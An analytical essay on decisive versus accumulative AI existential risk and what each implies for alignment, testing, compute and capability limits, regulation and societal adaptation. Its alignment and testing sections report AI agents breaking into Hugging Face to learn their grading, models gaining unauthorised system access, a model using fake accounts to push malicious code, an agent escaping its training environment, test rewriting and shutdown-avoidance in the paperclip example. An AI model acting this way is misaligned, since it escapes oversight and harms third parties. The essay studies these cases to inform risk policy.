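# Intervention priorities under decisive and accumulative models of AI risk

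## What are the decisive and accumulative models, and why do they call for different measures?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible collapse or loss of human potential. Researchers who take this possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen. Some expect one abrupt event, usually a takeover by a very powerful AI system whose goals conflict with human interests. Others expect a long run of smaller harms to employment, elections, public trust and computer security, which leave society too weak to survive a shock it could once have absorbed. People who fear the single event tend to favor spending on making AI systems safe before release and on controlling who can build them, while those who fear the slow decline tend to favor spending on institutions, monitoring harm, and backups for the systems society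 depends on.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes that would count as existential: extinction; a collapse after which people live on but can never restore a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost their influence over the course of civilisation and have no realistic way of regaining it. A disaster that killed millions of people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

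### The two hypotheses

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two views in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, later published in *Philosophical Studies*). Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is "abrupt large-scale events" that wipe humanity out or damage its potential beyond recovery. Her main illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses human intelligence. Its makers tell it to produce as many paperclips as possible, and it kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. The thought experiment assumes that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, and that most final goals give a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Kasirzadeh describes the hypothesis in terms of superintelligence but says her argument applies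 equally to narrower systems with extreme capabilities.

Under the accumulative hypothesis, "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" build up and weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience here means a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Even a modest trigger can cause collapse because society is already weakened when it arrives. She compares the process to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

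The decisive and accumulative hypotheses differ in where the disturbance comes from, how it spreads, and how it grows into a catastrophe. In the decisive case, the source is a single superintelligence, which can reach every part of society quickly if it has access to factories, energy grids and markets. In the accumulative case, many lesser AI systems each do local damage to a cluster of institutions, and the damage spreads along particular connections. For instance, governments extend AI surveillance, citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

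Each gain in computing power then makes the superintelligence better at getting more, and leaves people less able to intervene. A society under accumulating harm can at first correct itself, and may recover for a while. It becomes less able to do so as the damage mounts, until new disruptions reinforce the old ones.

Kasirzadeh sets her example of the accumulative hypothesis in 2040, when deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars from which civilisation may not recover.

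The claim that civilisation "may not recover" is the weak step in the argument. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19 as an example. That connection explains why a shock would spread everywhere, but not why people could not rebuild afterwards, and COVID-19 is an awkward example because the world got through it. Sienicki and Sienicki require an argument for why recovery would fail, because human populations are dispersed and live in very different circumstances.

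The decisive hypothesis also has a gap, earlier in its account of how catastrophe happens. Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that arguments for a sudden takeover typically leave out the concrete physical steps and treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence.

### From a causal chain to a priority

Each model describes a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. A measure has value under a model if it prevents a necessary step in that chain or makes one less likely. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. In an invented example, a chain of four steps at 50% each gives a probability of catastrophe of about 6%. A measure that lowers any one step to 25% halves that figure. A measure that affects none of the four steps leaves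 it unchanged, however effective it is in other ways.

This arithmetic suits the decisive model better than the accumulative one. In the accumulative model, harms feed back into one another, so the steps have no fixed order, and a disruption that a government stops in the economy may return through politics.

Alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend, shows how far a measure's value can depend on the model. Imagine a technique that reliably keeps very capable systems from hoarding resources or resisting shutdown. In the paperclip story it cuts the link between a harmless instruction and a murderous plan, and nothing after that link happens. In the 2040 scenario it cuts nothing. No system there needs to have escaped its owners: governments want the surveillance, employers want the automation, propagandists want the deepfakes and, on the natural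 reading, criminals want the blackout. The technique could work perfectly and the sequence would still run to its end. (A broader kind of alignment, which also made systems refuse harmful requests, would do more.)

Limits on what AI can do give a similar result. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who takes up Kasirzadeh's distinction, considers a world in which AI development hits a technical ceiling before producing systems powerful enough for a takeover. The systems already built could still spread through politics, the economy and the armed forces, and make all of them more fragile.

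Vredenburgh's model of a decisive risk is nuclear war, which a few people with central control over weapons could start. Her model of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis, which no single bank brings about. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. For a long time nothing went wrong, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, but past a certain point that stopped working. In her view, a serious AI accident might help against a decisive risk by rallying support for a ban on dangerous systems. A slowly weakening system may produce no such accident until it is close to failure, so someone has to look for the weakness. She suggests monitoring whole systems and stress-testing them, as central banks now do with simulated financial shocks.

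The two models also differ in how late a measure can still help. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides any extinction process into an origin, a phase of scaling up to global size, and an endgame that reaches the last survivors. People can try to prevent the origin, respond during the scaling, and rely on resilience in the endgame. If a takeover is as fast and self-reinforcing as the decisive model implies, there is little chance to intervene in the later two phases, so effort should go to preventing the origin. Under the accumulative model, measures can help in every phase, by reducing harms at the start, repairing them as they build up, and improving the odds of recovery after the trigger.

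Chin draws flowcharts of each pathway and reaches much the same division. Measures against sudden loss of control are mainly upstream, where companies develop models. For example, developers would halt when a system approached a dangerous ability to automate AI research. Upstream measures are hard to apply against gradual loss of control, because the hazard is general capability, which people want. Most of the work is therefore downstream, in how society absorbs AI and whether people's economic needs are met. Chin assigns no probabilities to any of the pathways, so the flowcharts show where a measure could go but not how much it would achieve.

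Kasirzadeh draws similar conclusions. For decisive risk, she recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict development protocols and coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she recommends distributed monitoring, in which separate bodies watch particular sectors, share what they find, and try to detect when the combined damage nears a critical threshold. She would combine the two in a tiered framework. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a regulator can intervene at a single point only when the danger has a single source. But monitoring alone does not break the causal links that lead to harm. A regulator who sees the threshold approaching still needs the power and the means to act, and Kasirzadeh's proposal covers these in much less detail.

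Kasirzadeh also argues that safety research should be rebalanced to give "equal attention" to the way social harms compound into existential threats, but she doesn't explain how she arrived at an equal share. Two dangers of the same size can warrant very different amounts of funding. One may be much cheaper to reduce, researchers may have good ideas for reducing one and none for the other (a difference in tractability), or one may already have most of the existing funding, so that additional funding would achieve more elsewhere. Kasirzadeh estimates none of these factors. The closest she comes to a supporting premise is her claim that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and she leaves quantifying accumulative risk to future work. Her case against neglecting the accumulative pathway is reasonable, but it doesn't establish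 that the pathway should receive half of the attention.

### A slow pathway without a trigger

A slow catastrophe need not end in a sudden collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which people lose their influence over the economy, government and culture as AI replaces them there, without a final blackout or war.

They argue that these systems serve people partly because people deliberately control them, through voting or consumer choice, but more importantly because the systems cannot run without people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and even harmful ideologies need enough living followers to carry them. By their figures, payments for labour had stayed at around 60% of US economic output for more than a century. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply removes the need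 for people. Firms that keep people in charge lose ground to firms that do not. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, much like states that live on oil revenue now. Companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing law and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

This chain doesn't require an AI system to seek power or a sudden jump in capability, and economic output might rise throughout. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call the alignment of individual systems with their designers' intentions "not sufficient", because the drift can continue while every system does exactly what its operator asked.

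Resilience may not help here either. In the 2040 scenario, spare capacity and manual controls for power grids would help stop the cyberattack from leading to general collapse. They would make no difference here, because the grids never fail. A society could become very good at surviving shocks while its people steadily lost their say in how it was run. The measures that would help are those that preserve human influence, and money spent against "slow" AI risk in general may fund none of them.

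Loss of influence becomes an existential catastrophe only when it is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their account, transferring authority can erode human agency, but the damage becomes existential only when people have no realistic means of restoring that agency.

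Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both slow pathways leave out society's defences. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse, with no meaningful opposition, conflict or collective action to slow or reverse the slide. This is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but answer that pressure in one system spills into the others and wears the resistance down. Still, resistance fails in both accounts, and neither work includes an estimate of how often it would. The objection is a reason to assign the slow pathways a lower probability, but it doesn't change the links within them. It also suggests that the ability to organise and push back is itself worth protecting.

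### Both models can be true

The decisive model does not rule out the accumulative one. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue that superintelligence might be sufficient for an existential catastrophe but is not necessary for one. Obstacles on one path may therefore do little to lower the chance of catastrophe if other paths stay open.

Existential risk can be written as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, where hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is weakness within human systems, and exposure is the contact between the two. Alignment and limits on development reduce the hazard, while stronger institutions and backup systems reduce vulnerability. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula only organises the problem, but it shows where people disagree. A believer in the decisive model can argue that society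 would be almost as vulnerable as it could be to a superintelligence whatever it did, so only reducing the hazard is worth funding. Whether this is right depends on how powerful the system would be and how quickly it would act.

Both models can be true, so the size of each risk is a better guide to spending than the question of which model is right. Dividing 100% of one's credence (the probability one assigns to a claim) between them would make sense only if exactly one could be true. To take invented numbers again, a person might put the chance of a decisive catastrophe this century at 4% and of an accumulative one at 3%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.96 × 0.97), or about 6.9%, and completely solving the first would leave the 3% risk unchanged. The same person might be quite sure that AI harms compound, and so accept the accumulative mechanism, while thinking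 that collapse is very unlikely.

Decisive and accumulative risks are probably not independent. Liu and colleagues suggest that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could damage international cooperation badly enough to weaken the response to all kinds of existential risk. Accumulating harm might then make a takeover more likely without itself causing a collapse.

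## What does the decisive model recommend, and how is each measure meant to work?

In the decisive model, a takeover requires four steps in turn: someone builds a system capable of it, the system acquires goals that conflict with human interests, it gains access to the outside world, and nobody stops it in time. Compute limits cap or license the computing power used to train or run AI, which makes such a system harder to build. Technical alignment tries to keep the system's goals from conflicting with human interests. Pre-deployment testing looks for dangerous abilities or conduct before a model is widely released, and is meant to keep a dangerous model from gaining access to the outside world. Stopping a takeover already under way receives the least attention because it might happen very quickly.

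### Technical alignment

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage is when models learn to solve science problems, write code and be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

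Much alignment work shapes this stage. A developer writes down the behaviour it wants, builds tasks that reward that behaviour, studies what the model then does, and corrects the tasks where something has gone wrong. The developer doesn't set the model's goal directly, so it rewards behaviour and hopes that the right goal produces it.

This can fail because the grader rewards something other than what the developer meant. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, and the grader checks only whether the program passes its tests. A model that rewrites the tests scores as well as one that fixes the fault, so training strengthens both behaviors equally. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of graded task environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to an article by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*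 (2026).

Alignment can also fail because good behavior in training does not carry over to situations that training left out. This is the more serious worry under the decisive model, because developers cannot safely rehearse the situation that matters most, in which a system could seize control. Everyone has to infer how the system would behave then from how it behaves when the stakes are lower.

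Its behaviour at lower stakes has not been reassuring in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 records of model activity and the fourth while gathering records for an outside evaluator. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as bad.

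The Claude cases are hard to interpret because the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model that believes it is attacking a practice target has not clearly shown bad goals. Anthropic made roughly this argument in a letter to Congress and later walked it back, according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The OpenAI case looks worse for alignment and is a small version of what the paperclip story predicts, since the agents sought information about their own grading by means that no one had authorised.

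Two documents from 2026 directly address whether alignment keeps current models safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It gives three reasons. First, the models are probably not hiding much ability from their developers. Second, severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed is "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Third, safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop a model that did misbehave.

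Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" judgment on four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed the training adversarially, a review of how it trained the models in question, and direct assessments of their conduct. Each on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. A model skilled at hiding its goals, for example, might pass the direct assessments and also have looked fine in everyday use. Anthropic is also less confident about what would happen if it were wrong, and rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from this kind of hidden misalignment.

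METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

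The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto its publication but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A critical finding published under those terms is fairly credible, at least as a sign that the reviewers did not soften it to please the company.

If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, then the low rating is little evidence that alignment works, and it will not last as they become stronger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic's rating for this danger had already risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Researchers cannot yet tell whether alignment training has worked or failed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring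 whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that when companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, training may simply have taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. For someone funding work against decisive risk, this is a reason to fund better ways of detecting misalignment as well as better ways of training it out, because a technique that no one can check gives a developer little basis for deciding to go ahead.

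### Testing before release

Testing reduces danger only if it finds a dangerous model and someone then acts on the finding. In a hypothetical example, if tests caught 80% of dangerous models and companies held back half of those, only 40% of dangerous models would be kept from release. Perfect tests would raise that to 50%, while holding back every model caught by the original tests would raise it to 80%.

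Testers look for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating AI research. They also examine how a model behaves, usually by giving it a task and an opportunity to cheat or deceive. They check whether safeguards such as filters and monitoring hold up when someone tries to get around them. A company decides in advance which results would count as a warning and whether it would respond by adding protections, restricting access, delaying the release or stopping training. Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use.

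The companies do most of this testing themselves. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and outside groups such as METR also do some. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot it ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined the danger that some of the AI agents the companies use internally might start operating outside their developers' control.

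That internal use is a problem for anyone who relies on testing before release. A misaligned system capable of takeover could act from inside the company before any customer had used it, with access to the company's computers and perhaps to the training of its successor. It could even act during the tests. The Hugging Face break-in and the four Claude incidents all happened during evaluations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in another evaluation, run by the AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Against decisive risk, the important checkpoint is therefore before a company starts using a model internally, and the test environment has to be secure enough to contain the model being tested. Anthropic does have a review before internal use,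 but Calvin complains that a second safety framework the company has adopted contains nothing binding on the subject.

Testing also depends on testers being able to tell when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Models now score near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area, so these tests cannot distinguish a model just past the threshold from one far beyond it.

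As a result, Anthropic and METR disagree about whether a warning has already been triggered. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research with its July 2026 models was low. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed about the risk but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, but outsiders have little to hold a developer to when it sets the threshold, can change it and runs the tests.

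Both Anthropic and OpenAI responded in autumn 2026 by giving outside evaluators access. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team (reported by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬, 2026, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In mid-November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

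The comparison with bank examiners overstates the embedded assessors' power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, while the assessors can only report, and the public doesn't learn everything they find. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable under the decisive model, because faster rivals are part of the danger. But the redactions mean everyone else has to take METR's word for its conclusions, and they limit a kind of openness that would also help against accumulating harm.

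Cotra values outside evaluators but has a more basic objection. She thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Better access helps an assessor form a judgement, but the assessor still lacks a standard to judge against.

What happens after a failure depends largely on what the company chooses to do. Calvin criticizes the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, for dropping the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a closed training environment, and both companies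 have reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. But these decisions came after real incidents, and a policy of stopping after incidents assumes that the first serious one will be survivable, which the decisive model gives reason to doubt.

### Compute limits

A compute limit is an attempt to keep anyone from building the dangerous system in the first place, or at least from building it without permission. Training a model takes a countable number of arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

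C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (adjustable internal numbers) that the model uses for each word fragment, and D is the number of fragments in its training text. A model with 1 trillion such parameters and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can work this out before starting, so a regulator can require an application in advance.

Under a licensing system, the regulator sets a threshold, perhaps 10²⁶ operations. A developer who plans to exceed it describes the training run, shows that the required security and testing are in place, and waits for approval. Under a strict cap, nobody may exceed the threshold. In both cases, the regulator needs a way to catch unauthorized runs above the threshold.

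Advanced AI chips are easier to track than software, which can be copied without trace. They are physical goods that a small number of companies design and manufacture, so sellers can record who buys them and where they go. Large training runs need many of these chips. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for a recent chip, then a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 30,000 chips about 96 days. Such a cluster fills a large building and draws tens of megawatts, so an inspector can find it. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also see that one customer has been using thousands of them for months.

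All this assumes that training compute is a good guide to how dangerous a model will be. The relationship weakens as developers find better algorithms, which let them get the same capability from fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed cap allows models that would once have needed gᵗ times as much compute. With threefold improvement a year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would after two years allow a model that once needed 9 × 10²⁶. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ by then. The run that once took 30,000 chips would take about 3,300, which are much easier to hide.

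The threefold figure is an assumption, and it may now be too low. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI data on how well the company's successive models predict a fixed body of text. Since early 2026 this measure has been improving about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. That doesn't give a value for g, because larger training runs and better data also improve prediction. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithmic progress has stopped or slowed. If efficiency were improving tenfold a year, then after two years the same cap would allow models that had initially needed a hundred times as much compute.

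Evidence from Anthropic suggests that thresholds in this range already miss important models. According to 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations per training run, and often far less. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers. Whether such a rule covers a particular Claude model depends on how it adds up separate runs on the same model. But a regulator who chose that number to cover only the most capable models would now cover fewer of them than intended.

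A compute limit could still slow the most expensive projects, and outsiders can check compliance without trusting the developer. It works best if the regulator lowers the threshold every year and uses it to decide which models to examine more closely, but it does not work as a permanent dividing line between safe and dangerous models.

### Limiting capability directly

One way around the efficiency problem is to limit what a model can do, however efficiently its developer trained it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits along these lines in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

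Their yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. For each fragment of a test text, one notes the probability p that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options each time. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ".

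Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on a series of limits and would not pass one until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough to go up to the next. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The agreement's force would depend on where the first limit is, who checks that companies keep to it, and what happens to a company that does not. Altman and Brockman leave all three open, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

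The speed of recent progress is also a difficulty. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If companies set the first limit 0.1 below their models' current level, they would have less than eight months to get their safeguards ready, compared with four and a half years at the old rate. OpenAI's test text also comes from its own codebase, so a shared limit would need a different text, or an outside body that could run every company's models on a secret one.

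Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate, but he set out three drawbacks. First, the measure doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability score. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the number looks worse without making the model less capable. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behavior.

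Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to a related problem in Anthropic's reply. Companies held at a limit could use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

The objection about reinforcement learning is the strongest because, if it is right, the limit could do harm. Shifting effort from the stage where models learn to predict text to the stage where flawed grading can teach them to cheat might reduce capability a little and increase misalignment a good deal. This objection applies less to Pachocki's proposal than the headlines suggest, since he wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would add three: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but testers are finding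 them hard to measure, and the results are open to dispute. A regulator has to choose between these and loss, which is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger.

### The bills before Congress

All of these arrangements are voluntary. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that would give some of these arrangements legal force, but none had become law. The news outlet Transformer compares the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up official evaluations, and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

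The three bills would regulate AI developers in different ways. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would rely mainly on evaluation and its power to block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, making testing part of a licensing process. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three to an enforced version of the perplexity proposal. However, most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they will be about five times as efficient by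 then.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that passing it would be clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. Calvin objects that it would make it extremely hard for the government to block a system. This matters a great deal under the decisive model, because officials who can block a system only after proving an imminent catastrophe are likely to act too late to stop a fast takeover, or to need evidence that current tests cannot provide.

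In principle, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would strengthen testing the most, because a model that failed could be denied approval, a consequence that testing otherwise lacks. But approval before release would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be better placed to see such a model.

### Does restriction buy enough time?

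Compute limits and licences are nonproliferation policies, which restrict how many actors can obtain powerful AI. One reason to restrict the number is that each additional actor raises the chance of a failure. Suppose that each organisation able to build a system capable of takeover has a 2% chance of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is about 6% with three such organisations and about 33% with twenty. Even a good alignment technique protects the world only if every organisation that needs it uses it.

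Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such a policy cannot hold for long. Nuclear nonproliferation has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they say, since the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the most capable models within months. Many companies also publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that anyone can download and run. To keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict these open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers may publish. It would have to start again with each new technology. A defence that relies on a single chokepoint also fails all at once if somebody finds a cheaper way to train models.

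They understate the role of chips, which are something of a physical bottleneck, though they constrain less as algorithms improve. Recent measurements mostly support what they say about the length of the delay. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

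Both figures compare models that people can already use, but the companies have stronger ones that they have not released. Anthropic's loss data include three internal models, from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above anything Anthropic sells. Open-weight developers are therefore more than three months behind the true frontier, though nobody outside the companies can say how far.

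The conclusion that restriction can provide only months of delay also doesn't follow from these numbers. The present lag arose under fairly light restriction, with export controls on chips but no general ban on publishing weights. A licensing system that covered open-weight models might lengthen it considerably. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that this is exactly the escalation they warn about, and that a government with that much control over AI would create its own dangers, including concentrated power. But that objection is mainly about the dangers of stricter controls and doesn't establish that the controls would fail.

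Even a few months' delay may be worth having if defenders can use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this, writing that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. Whether the extra time is enough depends on how quickly a defender can act. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have an equally good open-weight model six months later. A software company with early access can find and repair its flaws in that time, but a hospital or small electricity supplier that takes a year to update its systems cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such organisations to be among those at real risk. A delay does the most good when slower defenders are already being funded to catch up, which is why they call investment in resilience the "urgent priority".

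This exchange is about misuse, in which attackers and defenders have similar tools. It applies only in part to a takeover by a misaligned system. That danger would probably appear first at the company with the most capable model, where keeping the model from others does nothing to make it safe. A lead does give that company time to investigate a worrying result. If it is three months ahead, it can pause for about three months before others catch up, but its closest rivals are other closed developers, who may be only weeks behind. OpenAI gives this as its reason for wanting shared rules, and says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

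Three months might be long enough to trace a fault in a training environment and retrain the model, but it is a very short time to develop a method for detecting hidden goals, since researchers do not yet have one they trust.

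## What does the accumulative model recommend for institutions and infrastructure?

Most measures against decisive risk are meant to control which AI systems exist and who can use them, whereas measures against accumulating harm mostly assume that capable AI will spread and are meant to reduce the damage it does. For example, a hospital can't stop a criminal abroad from downloading a model that finds software flaws, but it can make its network harder to enter and prepare to keep its wards running if someone gets in.

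In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. They compare it with climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and preparing for a warmer climate is adaptation. They argue for it partly because training keeps getting cheaper, which also weakens compute limits. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to control every dangerous model might one day have to supervise private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

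### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In this account, harm from AI passes through five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Compute limits and pre-release testing act on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the later stages.

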